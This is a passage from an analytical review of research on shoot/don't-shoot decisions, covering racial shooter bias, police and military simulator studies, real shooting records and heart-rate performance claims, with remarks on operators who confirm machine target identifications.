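Like an officer warned by a dispatcher, an operator given a machine identification learns how another source has classified the target before deciding whether to attack. If Johnson and colleagues are right about how people search, asking the operator to confirm the identification may encourage the same narrow question, because the task is to check whether the object is the target the machine has named. The effect of a wrong label would then depend on how clear the picture is. In the drift-diffusion example from the previous section, a clear phone supplies evidence at 2 units per second toward holding fire. If a wrong label subtracts 0.5 from that rate, moving the thresholds from 1.4 to 3 units apart still cuts errors from 11% to 1%. But if the picture is so blurred that it supplies only 0.4, the label outweighs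 it. The same increase in caution then raises errors from 53% to 57%, so an operator who looks for longer becomes more likely to approve a wrongful attack.

Officers, however, get the warning before the encounter, so they can park farther away or approach behind cover, and they then see the suspect for themselves. The operator may see the label and the image at the same moment, with no time to prepare. The image may also be the one the machine used. If a shadow that looks like a rifle misled the machine, it may mislead the operator too, and an operator who treats the two judgments as independent will be too confident.

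A machine may also report a confidence level, and its makers can measure its error rate before anyone relies on it. Dispatchers rarely have comparable information. Johnson and colleagues propose that dispatchers ask callers how sure they are about a weapon and pass the answer on, which might have changed how the officer approached Tamir Rice. A machine could easily include its confidence level with each identification, and later experiments with machine advice test whether people use this information well. But an error rate is easy to misread. A system as accurate as the callers in the first example would sound reliable, even though half of the targets it flagged would be harmless.

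## Race and the first-person shooter task

A suspect's appearance can influence an officer much as a dispatcher's warning does. In 1999, four New York police officers shot and killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant, as he reached into his pocket. No one can test whether they would have shot a White man in his place, but experimenters can show people Black and White men holding the same objects and look for shooter bias, a difference in the speed or accuracy of shooting decisions that depends on the target's race or group.

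### The original game

Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) introduced the first-person shooter task in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*. Ten Black and ten White young men posed for four photographs each, two with a gun and two with a harmless object such as a phone or wallet. The researchers placed these 80 images on 20 photographs of empty places such as parks, train stations and hotel entrances, and varied the timing so that players could not predict when or where a man would appear.

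In the first experiment, players had 850 milliseconds to respond. Under the game's usual scoring, they lost twice as many points for a miss as for a false alarm. They also lost 10 points for a late response. The best scorers won small cash prizes.

Race was irrelevant to the task, since half of the men of each race were armed and a player could get a perfect score by looking only at their hands. Players had been told to expect a memory test on the faces, but overall they recognized the faces no better than chance. Race still affected their decisions. The table compares the first experiment, with 40 students, to a second in which 39 students had 630 milliseconds to respond.

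| Measure | 850 ms, White | 850 ms, Black | 630 ms, White | 630 ms, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to shoot armed men | 554 ms | 544 ms | 449 ms | 451 ms |
| Misses | 3.5% | 2.0% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Time to spare unarmed men | 623 ms | 634 ms | 513 ms | 523 ms |
| False alarms | 6.2% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 16.5% |

When students had the longer time limit, they shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds sooner than armed White men, and took about 10 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. With the shorter limit, race no longer reliably affected their speed, but it had a larger effect on their errors.

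### How a short window turns slowness into errors

The drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up to a threshold, explains this change. Suppose the evidence for holding fire builds up at 2.2 units per second when an unarmed man is White and 1.8 when he is Black. If the thresholds are 2 units apart, the person decides about 82 milliseconds later for the Black man but wrongly shoots only 2.7% of unarmed Black men and 1.2% of unarmed White men. A short response window forces the person to decide on less evidence, which the model represents by moving the thresholds closer together. If they are 1 unit apart and the bias in the evidence stays the same, the delay shrinks to 17 milliseconds, while wrongful shootings rise to 14.2% for unarmed Black men and 10.0% for unarmed White men.

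In the 630-millisecond experiment, the students' sensitivity (d′) was almost identical for White and Black targets, at 2.47 and 2.48. Their criterion (c) was 0.03 for White targets and −0.24 for Black targets, so they required less evidence before shooting a Black man. Given the game's scoring, the best c was about −0.28 for both races. The students were therefore close to the best criterion for Black targets and too cautious with White ones. The difference between their two criteria is the bias, because the best criterion was the same for both groups.

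The rise in false alarms for Black men depends somewhat on leaving out a few images. Correll and colleagues excluded six that caused unusually many errors, including one of an unarmed Black man whom more than 90% of players shot. With all the images included, the difference in false alarms was not significant, although the overall pattern of bias remained.

The bias does not seem to require personal hostility. In a third experiment, its size varied with students' awareness of a cultural stereotype of Black people as violent and with their contact with Black people, but not with their own racial prejudice. In a fourth experiment, Black and White adults showed equal bias. The researchers conclude that knowing the stereotype is enough to produce the bias, even in people who reject the stereotype.

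Later studies suggest a smaller average effect. *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (Mekawi and Bresin, 2015) combined 42 studies. Participants shot armed Black targets faster than armed White ones, by 0.13 standard deviations, and were slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black targets than unarmed White ones, by 0.11. Their threshold for shooting was 0.19 standard deviations lower for Black targets, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.37. Mekawi told NPR (2015) that people who think they are unprejudiced may still show bias in split-second decisions.

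In the 630-millisecond experiment, the difference in criterion (c) was about 0.9 standard deviations, nearly five times the average. If scores vary as much as they did in that experiment, the average effect lowers c by about 0.06. A person with a d′ of 2.4 and a c of 0 would then wrongly shoot about one more unarmed man in every 80.

### Officers and the people they police

*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared police officers with civilians on the 850-millisecond game. The players were 124 Denver officers, 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar, and civilians recruited at motor vehicle offices in Denver, 127 of whom were included in the analysis.

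| Group | Faster to shoot armed Black men by | Slower to spare unarmed Black men by | c, White targets | c, Black targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver civilians | 10 ms | 14 ms | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Denver officers | 12 ms | 16 ms | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Officers from 14 states | 8 ms | 13 ms | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All three groups showed a similar racial bias in speed. The civilians had a clearly lower criterion for shooting Black targets. The Denver officers showed a weaker difference in criterion that just missed significance (p = 0.07), and the seminar officers showed none. Both groups of officers were faster overall than the civilians and better at telling guns from other objects.

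It is less certain that officers' final decisions are less biased than civilians'. Overall, the bias in c did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.16), but players made so few errors that c was hard to measure. The researchers therefore ran the 630-millisecond version with 31 other officers and 45 other civilians. The civilians' c was −0.19 for White targets and −0.30 for Black ones, while the officers' was −0.12 and −0.07. The difference in bias between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Two borderline results in the same direction make a real difference likely but not certain. Plant and Peruche had also found bias in the errors of 50 Florida officers during their first 80 trials, though it faded over the next 80.

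Correll and colleagues attribute the officers' advantage to practice. They argue that a trained person still notices race and associates it with danger, which slows some decisions, but waits until the object is clear before acting. Two further findings support this explanation. Like civilians, 39 recruits who had not yet begun weapons training at the police academy had a lower criterion for Black targets. In addition, 58 students lost their bias in criterion by their second round of the game, though their bias in speed did not change. The criterion bias was back when they returned two days later, and it disappeared again in the second round.

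Motivation could produce the same pattern. Several officers refused to answer questions about their racial attitudes or said they would not answer honestly, so some probably guessed the purpose of the game. A person determined not to shoot an unarmed Black man can avoid errors more easily than they can avoid a 10-millisecond delay. But motivation doesn't readily explain why students lost the bias within minutes and regained it in two days.

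Among the officers from 14 states, bias in speed was larger in those who served bigger cities, areas with more violent crime and areas with more Black residents. None of these characteristics predicted bias in the criterion. Everyday experience may strengthen the association between race and danger without changing whom officers decide to shoot, at least when they have only one task to do in a quiet room.

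### When attention is divided

If trained people avoid bias through effort, a second task should bring the bias back. Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, using students rather than officers. They recruited 139 students and analyzed 122, of whom 54 had completed 116 practice trials and 68 had completed 16. On each trial of the game, students had 630 milliseconds to respond and also heard a digit. Under low load they ignored the digit, under medium load they said whether it was higher or lower than five, and under high load they compared it with the digit from the trial before.

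The table shows how much lower the students' criterion was for Black targets than for White ones.

| Load | Novices | Trained students |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| High | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Practice removed racial bias in students' decisions to shoot when they could give the game their full attention, but not when they also had to compare digits. The digit task also made both trained students and novices worse at telling guns from other objects, although trained students still tended to do better. Distraction therefore seems to weaken the effect of practice on bias more than its effect on this ability.

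The bias came back under high load because the trained students became more reluctant to shoot White men but stayed about as ready as before to shoot Black men. Between low and high load, their average c rose from −0.02 to 0.17 for White targets but hardly moved for Black targets, from −0.03 to −0.06. Because their sensitivity had fallen, wrongful shots (false alarms) at Black men still rose from 16% to 22%, while those at White men rose only from 17% to 19%.

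Part of the statistical result comes from the novices, whose bias was smaller under load. Singh and colleagues did not predict this change, and it may be chance. Each student also saw only about 12 targets of each kind at each level of load. The researchers suggest that fear and fatigue might weaken officers' control the way the digits did, but the experiment included neither. They worry that training may reduce bias only in the calm conditions where researchers usually measure it.

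### Cortisol and armed Black targets

Akinola and Mendes (2012), in *Stress-induced cortisol facilitates threat-related decision making among police officers*, put officers under social stress that involved no threat to the officers themselves. They recruited 81 male officers in Massachusetts and analyzed data from 73. Each officer played a supervisor dealing with an angry citizen, a Black actor who said that another officer had abused him because of his race. Two evaluators watched with neutral expressions, and the researchers told the officer that the exercise might influence how the department handled promotions. The evaluators stayed in the room while the officer played the 850-millisecond game.

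Officers' average cortisol rose from 0.19 to 0.33 micrograms per deciliter. They failed to shoot 8% of armed Black men and 13% of armed White men, and shot unarmed men of both races at similar rates (8% and 9%). Officers with larger rises in cortisol made fewer errors with armed Black targets (a correlation of −0.25). The link was weaker for armed White targets (−0.14) and could easily have arisen by chance.

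The experiment found that officers' hormone levels correlated with their errors, but it does not establish that stress increases bias. Every officer went through the role play, so the experiment cannot show how any of them would have shot without it. Officers who react strongly to being judged may also differ in other ways, such as taking the game more seriously. The correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in errors, and each officer saw just ten armed Black men.

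Larger rises in cortisol went with a higher d′ for Black targets, and cortisol had no clear link to errors with unarmed targets. This does not fit a lower criterion for shooting Black men, which should have led officers to shoot more unarmed Black men as well. It is also uncertain whether cortisol helped specifically with Black targets, because the correlations for armed Black and armed White targets did not differ significantly. If the difference is real, stress may focus attention on the people whom officers associate with danger. That would still be unequal treatment, and Akinola and Mendes point out that overlooking armed White men endangers officers and bystanders.

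### Biased expectations or biased evidence

Race could lower the criterion in two ways. People might start closer to a decision to shoot when they see a Black man, or they might interpret the object in his hand differently. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* points out that players have little time to lean either way before judging the object, because the man appears with it already in his hand. Its analysis of four experiments found the effect mainly in the drift rate, meaning that players treated objects held by Black men as stronger evidence for shooting. Race can also have opposing effects on different parts of the decision, so equal error rates don't guarantee that people treat both groups alike.

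Pleskac and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion with 659 Milwaukee officers in their video simulator. Officers mistakenly shot more unarmed Black suspects than White ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. A critical blog post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (Replication Index, 2025), puts the ratio at about 1.5, with an interval from roughly 1 to 2. When officers fired at unarmed, non-antagonistic suspects, they fired an average of 2.4 shots at Black men and 1.6 at White men. Race made no credible difference to whether or when officers gripped their pistols, which fits the model's result that the bias arose once the object was visible.

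The researchers had not predicted this pattern. They calculated that an identical study would find it again about 81% of the time, but they based this figure on the effect they observed, so it will be too high if that effect was partly luck. The study also used only ten actors of each race. Pleskac and colleagues found that decisions varied more between scenarios and between suspects than between officers, and they accept that suspects' behavior in particular scenarios may explain part of the race effect.

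Not every test supports the idea that race biases how people accumulate evidence. *Examining Racial Bias in Evidence Accumulation* (Carrillo, 2024) found no significant effect of race on how efficiently people searched for objects or how fast they accumulated evidence. People found guns more efficiently than other objects whichever race they had been primed with.

### Officers who were slower to shoot Black suspects

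James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, found the opposite of the usual bias. They tested 80 patrol officers with life-size video scenarios and realistic weapons. The officers took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones and were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects, even though they associated Black people with weapons in a separate test.

James and colleagues explain this as caution. An officer who shoots a Black suspect may expect more public anger and legal trouble, and a realistic encounter leaves time to consider those consequences. On this view, the keyboard game measures an automatic association that officers override in practice. Researchers who trust the keyboard results can reply that officers in a simulator know they are being watched, and may be more careful about race than they would be unobserved on the street.

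The two sets of results are compatible if officers require more evidence before shooting a Black suspect but also read ambiguous evidence as more threatening. The balance between these two tendencies could differ between scenarios. Realism alone can't explain the disagreement, because the Milwaukee officers also faced filmed suspects and used realistic handguns, but they made more mistakes with some of the Black suspects.

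### Dress, age and sex on a screen

An operator viewing a distant or thermal image may not be able to see a person's race, but can often make out their clothing, their build or who they are with. *The MMRMA Deadly Force Project* (Aveni, 2008) found that suspects' age, ethnicity, sex and clothing were all related to whether police officers shot them in ambiguous situations, while the officers' own age, sex and experience made little difference.

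Recent information can strengthen a group association. The University of Chicago Booth School's *Shoot, or Don't Shoot?* describes an experiment in which people who had read about armed robberies by Black men then set a lower criterion for shooting Black targets, while those who had read about White robbers showed no bias. A briefing about who carried out yesterday's attack might affect an operator similarly. Racial bias may persist even when targets are rare. *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias* reports that false alarms generally fell as guns became rarer in the game, but the advantage in speed and accuracy for armed Black targets generally grew.

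Specific information about an individual may reduce racial bias in decisions to shoot. In *Dispatch Information and Police Use of Force*, Johnson (2017) found that information from a dispatcher removed this bias in the shooter task. A machine identification might likewise replace the operator's assumptions about a group, but it might also reinforce them, especially if monitoring a radio or several video feeds leaves the operator with little attention to spare.

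Clothing or age may help predict who is hostile, unlike race in the game. Suppose 10% of the people in an area are hostile, but 20% of the men in a certain kind of dress are. For the invented officer with a d′ of 2.82, who considers both errors equally bad, the best c falls from 0.78 to 0.49 for those men. This raises the share of harmless men dressed that way who are attacked from 1.4% to 2.9%.

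The operator may also count the same cue twice. If the machine's 20% estimate already accounts for the clothing, an operator who adjusts for it again will put the chance at 36%. None of these experiments combined cues such as dress, age or sex with a machine identification, so they cannot show whether operators would make this mistake.

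## Realistic scenarios and what they say about real shootings

In a keyboard game, the participant never speaks to the man who may be holding a gun. Real encounters often begin with minutes of talk, during which officers may calm the person down, step back or misjudge them. Some researchers therefore use live actors and longer scenarios. These exercises are more like police work, but each participant makes only a few decisions and everyone knows that nobody will die.

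### A man with a knife and a bystander with a phone

In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) put 122 Canadian police officers through the same scenario, each alone and without backup. Each officer carried a pistol converted to fire a laser and wore a belt that shocked them if an actor's shot hit them. Before starting, they felt a shock at the belt's lowest setting and learned that a hit would give them one at the highest.

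The call was about a man who had been drinking heavily in breach of his probation. A bystander opened the apartment door, said the man had committed an assault and demanded that the officer remove him. The man sat at a table across the room with a knife partly hidden in front of him. He eventually put the knife to his throat and threatened to kill himself, then threw it on the floor regardless of what the officer had said or done. A little later he pulled out a gun and started shooting. When the officer shot the man, the bystander quickly took out a phone, pointed it at the officer and said he was recording.

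Thirty-four officers (27.9%) shot someone they should have spared. Twenty shot only the bystander, nine shot only the man while he was threatening himself with the knife, and five made both errors. About one officer in five shot the bystander, somewhat fewer than the 28% of Taylor's officers who shot a man with a phone after hearing nothing about a weapon. The officers in this study had just come under fire, so they had good reason to expect another attack.

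The scenario can't show whether these officers saw poorly or were too ready to fire. No bystander ever raised a gun, so there is no hit rate from which to calculate d′ or c. It also can't show how many errors stress caused, because nobody went through a calm version.

Shooting the man with the knife was a different kind of mistake. The officers were right about the knife but wrong to treat a man who threatened only himself as a threat to others, and a clearer view would not have helped. An operator could make the same mistake even if a system correctly identifies a man carrying a rifle, because he could be a guard or a farmer.

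### Why training might make an error more likely

Baldwin and colleagues sorted the officers into eight levels of training, from those who had taken two courses to members of a tactical team. Training helped with the scenario as a whole. Police trainers who watched the videos gave the least trained officers an average score of about 50% and the tactical officers 74%.

But each extra level of training raised the odds of shooting the man with the knife by 37%, and each extra year of service raised them by 12%. (The odds are the chance of shooting divided by the chance of not shooting.) If these effects are real, the odds are about nine times as high at the top level of training as at the bottom, and they triple over ten years of service. Neither training nor service reliably changed whether officers shot the bystander.

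The researchers suggest that training may teach officers the overly simple rule that a weapon calls for lethal force. They draw on the theory of recognition-primed decision-making, in which experienced people recognize a familiar kind of situation and take the first workable course of action without comparing alternatives. Deciding this way is fast and works well under stress, but it fails when a situation only resembles the familiar one. An officer who has practiced against many knife attacks may see a knife and respond to an attack that isn't happening.

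The statistics are too weak to establish this. Only 14 officers shot the man with the knife, and the analysis used them to estimate three effects: training, service and stress. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that calls for at least five such cases per effect, or 15 here. The result for training only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and the true increase per level of training could be anywhere from almost nothing to 88%. The tactical officers' results also fit this finding poorly. Only about two of the 14 tactical officers made any lethal error, so at most 14% of them shot the man with the knife, compared with 11.5% of all officers. The result for years of service is somewhat firmer (p = 0.014). It seems safer to conclude that training did not visibly protect officers from this error than that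 training caused it.

Officers with higher physiological stress, estimated from their heart rhythms, were also more likely to shoot the man with the knife. However, the researchers measured this stress from the moment an officer noticed the knife until the officer touched the man, a period that includes the shooting. The higher stress could therefore have been either a cause of the shooting or a result of it.

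### Soldiers clearing a building

Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues studied 24 American soldiers and marines on a close-combat course. Before the training, each cleared a practice building with a rifle that fired non-lethal rounds. Three role players were inside: an armed attacker and two unarmed people, one behaving aggressively and one passive. The unarmed two had instructions to obey any command.

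All 24 participants shot the attacker. Six also shot the aggressive unarmed role player, and two shot the passive one. One person shot both, so seven people (29%) made at least one error. Aggressive behavior may well make wrongful shots more likely, but the experiment is too small to establish this. Of the two unarmed role players, five people shot only the aggressive one and one person shot only the passive one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

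After the course, nobody shot an unarmed role player. Seven people improved and none got worse, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. But there was no comparison group, and the participants had taken the same kind of test before, so they could have learned to expect an aggressive person without a gun. The results also count all 24 participants in the second test, although one missed it because of illness.

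During the course, pairs of participants fired pistols at each other in a duel that lasted 28 minutes on average, with about five minutes spent shooting. The average participant was hit by 69 rounds. When asked immediately afterward, participants underestimated the duel's length by 13 minutes and the number of hits by 43. Those who had shot an unarmed role player before the course underestimated more than the rest. The researchers suggest that stress makes people less aware of what is happening around them, and that trainers could use such questions to find people who are not ready for the field.

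It is too early to draw firm conclusions from this study. It estimates that the odds of shooting an unarmed person were 93 times higher for each standard deviation by which participants further underestimated the hits they took, but the plausible range runs from 1.7 times to more than 5,000. The measure may also reflect how long each duel lasted. Instructors ended a duel only when they were satisfied with the participant, so people who struggled probably fought for longer and took more hits. Because the researchers subtracted each estimate from the true figure, someone who recalled half of 100 hits would seem much less aware than someone who recalled half of 40.

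### A video game and a military simulator

More expensive equipment may add little when studying how people decide whom to shoot. In *Measuring Lethal Force Performance in the Lab*, Blacker, Pettijohn and colleagues (2021) tested people with different levels of experience on both a video game and a military-grade shooting simulator, and found that performance on the two was correlated. People with firearms expertise shot more accurately than novices on the military simulator, and experienced gamers shot more accurately than novices in the game, but neither group caused fewer unintended casualties than novices. Blacker and colleagues therefore recommend the military simulator for testing experts or measuring aim, and consider the game good enough for studying decisions.

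The correlation means that people who do relatively well on one simulator tend to do relatively well on the other. They could still make twice as many errors on one as on the other. Both simulators could also be poor guides to behavior on the street, because two tests can agree by sharing the same flaws.

One such flaw is an accidental clue to the right answer. On many ranges, hostile targets have printed scoring rings and, after some use, bullet holes, while harmless targets have neither. In *How unintentional cues can bias threat assessments during shoot/don't-shoot simulations*, Biggs, Pistone and colleagues (2021) showed people figures who were pointing guns or holding phones. Both rings and bullet holes influenced people's judgments when only hostile figures had them. When harmless figures had the same marks too, the marks no longer affected response times, because they no longer distinguished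 hostile figures from harmless ones.

A trainee who has learned to look for bullet holes will have a high d′ on the range but may be no better at telling a gun from a phone, so range scores can overstate that skill. Trainers can easily fix this by putting the same rings and holes on the harmless targets.

### Expecting to shoot

Other flaws probably make people more willing to shoot in simulators than at work. One is that hostile people are far more common in simulators. The police force that Baldwin and colleagues studied has about 21 shootings a year, or roughly one for every 130,000 recorded incidents. Even when its officers display or point a gun, they go on to shoot less than 1% of the time. These figures count shootings, not hostile people, but they make it unlikely that the share of hostile people officers meet is anywhere near the half used in many experiments.

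Participants also know that a test of shooting will probably give them someone to shoot. For *Norwegian Police Officers Experiences from Armed Confrontations* (2025), Henriksen, Barland and Kruke interviewed 30 officers who had each held fire when facing someone they believed they could lawfully shoot. Several said they would have shot the same person in training. One said that when instructors hand out the blue training weapons, officers know they will be shooting at some point. Others said that a role player in a scary mask often gets shot, but on a real call they see the eyes of a desperate person.

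The officers gave many reasons for not firing. They needed time to assess the person, feared killing them or hitting someone else, worried about breaking the firearms rules or found it hard to fire the first shot. In three of the 30 cases the person turned out to be unarmed, so holding fire prevented the error that simulators measure, shooting an unarmed person. In most of the others the person had a knife, a gun or a replica. Some officers recognized that by waiting they had moved the risk from that person to themselves and bystanders.

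Officers who did fire described the same reluctance. Henriksen and Kruke (2020), in *Norwegian Police Use of Firearms*, examined official investigations of 24 police shootings between 2005 and 2018 and interviewed ten officers who had shot at someone. Most of the ten had set a limit on how far they would let the threat go, then let the person go well past it before firing. In 23 of the 24 shootings, police had first tried something milder, such as a warning or pepper spray. In 21, the person was already attacking or starting to attack. In 2016, police fired in only two of the 5,816 assignments for which they had armed themselves.

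These interviews can't show how much training differs from real life. Henriksen and colleagues deliberately looked for officers who had held fire, and some were recalling events from years earlier. Norwegian police also normally patrol without guns, so their reluctance may not be typical of officers who carry one every day. But fear of killing someone probably affects officers in other countries too, and no simulator reproduces it.

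People in simulators also don't fear being killed. The shocks in the camouflage experiment hardly raised soldiers' anxiety, though stronger methods exist. In the duels between soldiers and marines, average cortisol rose from 0.13 to 0.83 micrograms per deciliter, perhaps partly because of exertion. In the Canadian scenario, officers' heart rates peaked at about 150 beats per minute, close to the 146 that an earlier study recorded when officers drew their guns to arrest someone. Their state of mind may still have differed, because the Canadian officers knew that they could not be seriously hurt and that a mistake would not lead to investigation, prosecution or dismissal.

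People in a simulator face little danger and can't kill anyone, and these two differences from real shootings probably have opposite effects. Simulators will produce too few wrongful shots if danger makes people readier to shoot, and too many if the prospect of killing someone makes them hold back. The Norwegian accounts suggest that the second effect can be larger, at least for officers who have time to think about the consequences.

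### Mistaken threats in Philadelphia

Police records show that officers mistake harmless things for threats in real encounters too. *An Assessment of Deadly Force in the Philadelphia Police Department*, sponsored by the US Department of Justice's COPS Office, covers 364 shootings between 2007 and 2013. Of the 382 suspects involved, 56% had firearms and 59 were unarmed.

| What happened | Unarmed suspects |
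|---|---|
| Officer mistook an object or movement for a threat | 29 |
| Physical struggle | 20 |
| Officer mistook a toy or fake gun for a real one | 6 |
| Suspect was with an armed accomplice | 3 |
| Gun went off by accident | 1 |

About half of the unarmed suspects were therefore victims of the kind of error that shoot/don't-shoot tasks measure. In some of these cases the officer misread a movement, such as a tug at the waistband, and there was no object to identify. A third of the cases were struggles, which experiments with figures on a screen cannot reproduce. In these, officers often said that the suspect had tried to take their gun.

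The review reports that about 15% of suspects were unarmed, which is easily confused with the share of unarmed people whom officers shot. The invented officer who shoots 95% of hostile people and 12% of harmless ones has a false-alarm rate of 12% regardless of how many people are hostile. If half are hostile, 11% of the people the officer shoots will be harmless, but if only one in ten is hostile, 53% will be. Calculating a false-alarm rate from Philadelphia's 15% would require knowing how many people officers confronted but did not shoot, and the review covers only shootings.

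The same gap limits what the records show about race. Mistaken threats made up 8.8% of the cases with Black suspects and 3.1% of those with White suspects, but the White figure is a single case, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Officers' own accounts help with what the records leave out, though memory makes them unreliable. In *'Gun! Gun! Gun!'* (Harris, Eccles and colleagues, 2016), skilled officers described real events in which they might have been killed. They had coped mostly by concentrating on the problem in front of them, and had adapted their decisions to the situation. In a survey that Baldwin and colleagues cite, however, 74% of 157 officers said they had acted on automatic pilot during a shooting. These findings could both be true if people reason quickly without noticing it at the time. When one of the Norwegian officers wrote up his encounter, he was surprised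 by how much thinking he had done in a second or two.

### Error rates and directions of effect

How often people shoot someone harmless varies widely between realistic exercises. Some of the figures below come from *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, which covers 15 eye-tracking experiments published between 2010 and 2025.

| Participants | Harmless person | Share who were shot |
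|---|---|---|
| Rookie officers, Canada | Person with a phone | 61.5% |
| Elite officers, Canada | Person with a phone | 18.2% |
| Soldiers and marines before training | Aggressive role player | 25% |
| Soldiers and marines before training | Passive role player | 8% |
| Canadian officers after a gunfight | Bystander with a phone | 20.5% |
| Experienced German officers | Non-threatening person | 0% |

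The differences probably come as much from the scenarios as from the people. A designer can set the error rate almost anywhere by changing how fast the phone appears and what happens just before. Shooting accuracy also varies with the setting. It was 18% in the Philadelphia incidents, whereas Baldwin and colleagues cite scores of nearly 90% on annual range tests. An error rate from a simulator is therefore a very poor estimate of the rate on the street or at an operator's screen.

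The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to real shootings than its size. Suppose the invented officer, whose d′ is 2.82, considers both errors equally bad and always uses the best criterion. The officer will shoot 7.9% of harmless people if half of the people are hostile, as in many simulators, but only 0.12% if one person in 100 is hostile. If danger makes a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, both rates rise, to 12.2% and 0.26%.

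Danger increases wrongful shootings both in the simulator and on the street, but simulator results don't accurately predict the size of the increase. In the simulator, the rate rises by 4.3 percentage points, or 54%. The rise on the street is only about one-thirtieth as large in percentage points, but it more than doubles the rate there.

An effect can even reverse if a simulator leaves out something that interacts with it. For example, officers in one realistic simulator were slower to shoot armed Black suspects, the opposite of the usual result in the keyboard game. The effect of fear may also reverse, since stronger fear might delay shots that mild fear speeds up. Almost half of the Canadian officers reported freezing at least slightly.

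The evidence that stress increases wrongful shootings is narrower than *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* suggests when it calls this a consistent finding. The clearest figures come from two experiments by the Dutch group that used the cannon. Another experiment it cites measured officers' aim. In a third, stress increased wrongful shootings of Black suspects among people who believed strongly in innate racial differences, but people without such beliefs showed the opposite pattern. All 15 experiments come from Europe or North America, most are of moderate quality, and some tested students or cadets. The experiment in which American soldiers shot more friends under threat of shock is useful independent support, but it also took place in a simulator.

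The direction of an effect is more believable when it appears in simulators with different weaknesses. By that standard, the evidence is stronger for the effect of prior information than for the effect of threat. The effect of prior information appeared both among Taylor's officers, who each made one decision in front of a life-size film, and among Johnson's participants, who made many decisions at a keyboard.

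## Claims that performance fails above a given heart rate

A chart used in police and military training divides heart rate into colored bands and links each band to the loss of particular abilities. In the Canadian scenario with the knife and the hidden gun, officers' heart rates peaked at about 150 beats per minute (bpm). According to the chart, most of them should have been losing control of complex movements by then. If the chart were right, a cheap chest strap could show when someone was no longer fit to decide whether to shoot.

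### The chart and its sources

The chart appears in *On Combat* (2004), by Loren Christensen and Dave Grossman, a former Army Ranger who taught psychology at West Point. *Combat Psychology and Sports Performance* (2009) reproduces the chart's heart-rate bands.

| Heart rate (bpm) | Color | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60–80 | White/yellow | Normal resting rate |
| Above 115 | | Fine motor skill deteriorates |
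| 115–145 | Red | Best level for complex motor skills and reaction time |
| Above 145 | | Complex motor skills deteriorate |
| 145–175 | Gray | The losses of the black band may begin |
| Above 175 | Black | Thinking deteriorates, and peripheral vision, near vision and depth perception fail |

A martial artist's blog post, *Quit Playing Games with My Heart* (2017), traces the numbers through a 1997 encyclopedia article to Bruce Siddle, a trainer who wrote the article with Grossman. Siddle's book *Sharpening the Warrior's Edge* cites two studies for them. Siddle reports that people in Levitt and Gutin's *Multiple choice reaction time and movement time during physical exertion* (1971) did best on a five-choice reaction task at 115 bpm and worst at 175. In Levitt's 1972 work, people did best between 115 and 145 bpm and clearly worse at 80 and 175.

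The red band therefore has some basis in data. But both studies raised heart rates through exercise and measured how quickly people reacted and moved, so they can't show at what heart rate a frightened person loses peripheral vision or the ability to reason. Even the effect of exercise on reaction time can change with repeated testing. *The effect of various levels of strenuous to exhaustive exercise* (Bender and McGlynn, 1976) tested ten people on a treadmill three times, a week apart. Harder exercise slowed their reactions, but by less in each successive test.

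Later retellings made the evidence sound stronger than it was. A newspaper column, MindaNews' *The hammering heart* (2006), attributed the thresholds to "Siddle's original research data". The numbers also changed. American Cop, a police magazine, gives 145 bpm as Siddle's threshold for losing fine motor skill, but the chart gives 115. Police Chief Magazine's *The Impact of Stress in Critical Incidents* describes training literature according to which reasoning fails completely at 170 bpm.

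Grossman and Christensen themselves advise caution about specific numbers, which they say vary with training and fitness. They add that the bands apply only when fear has raised the heart rate, and that sprinting to 200 bpm doesn't have the same effect. This would explain why athletes can perform well at heart rates in the black band. The elite Polish junior hockey players in the blog post, for example, had heart rates that peaked at about 195 bpm on average. But if exercise doesn't count, the two studies Siddle cites don't support the chart either. Vonk (2008), in *Police Performance Under Stress*, points out that the supposed optimal zone came from studies of physical exertion.

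### One number with many causes

A heart rate of 150 may mean that an officer is terrified, has just run up the stairs, or both, and a heart-rate monitor alone can't show which. In *Physical evidence of police officer stress*, Anderson, Litzenberger and Plecas paired heart-rate readings with a record of what officers were physically doing on 76 full shifts to separate fear from exertion in real police work.

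Some very high heart rates occur with little exertion. *Physiological impact of stress inoculation training* cites officers whose heart rates reached 185 to 198 bpm while they drove urgently to a domestic incident. Those rates are well inside the chart's black band, yet driving takes coordination and judgment. The readings don't show how well the officers drove, but a total loss of either ability would probably have been noticed.

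People also differ too much for one set of numbers to fit everyone. A common rule of thumb puts maximum heart rate at 220 minus age, which is 195 at age 25 and 170 at age 50. By that rule, many 50-year-olds could never reach the black band. In a study of 57 Canadian officers, resting heart rates ranged from 55 to 101.

Heart rate can even fall as a person gets ready to act. *Effects of task difficulty on performance* (Henderson, 2024) describes experiments in which people's hearts slowed between a warning signal and the signal to move, perhaps because their attention had turned outward. In the experiment with faint stripes, hearts slowed more under threat of shock. A low reading just before a decision may therefore indicate preparation rather than calm.

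### Heart rate in a Marine Corps simulator

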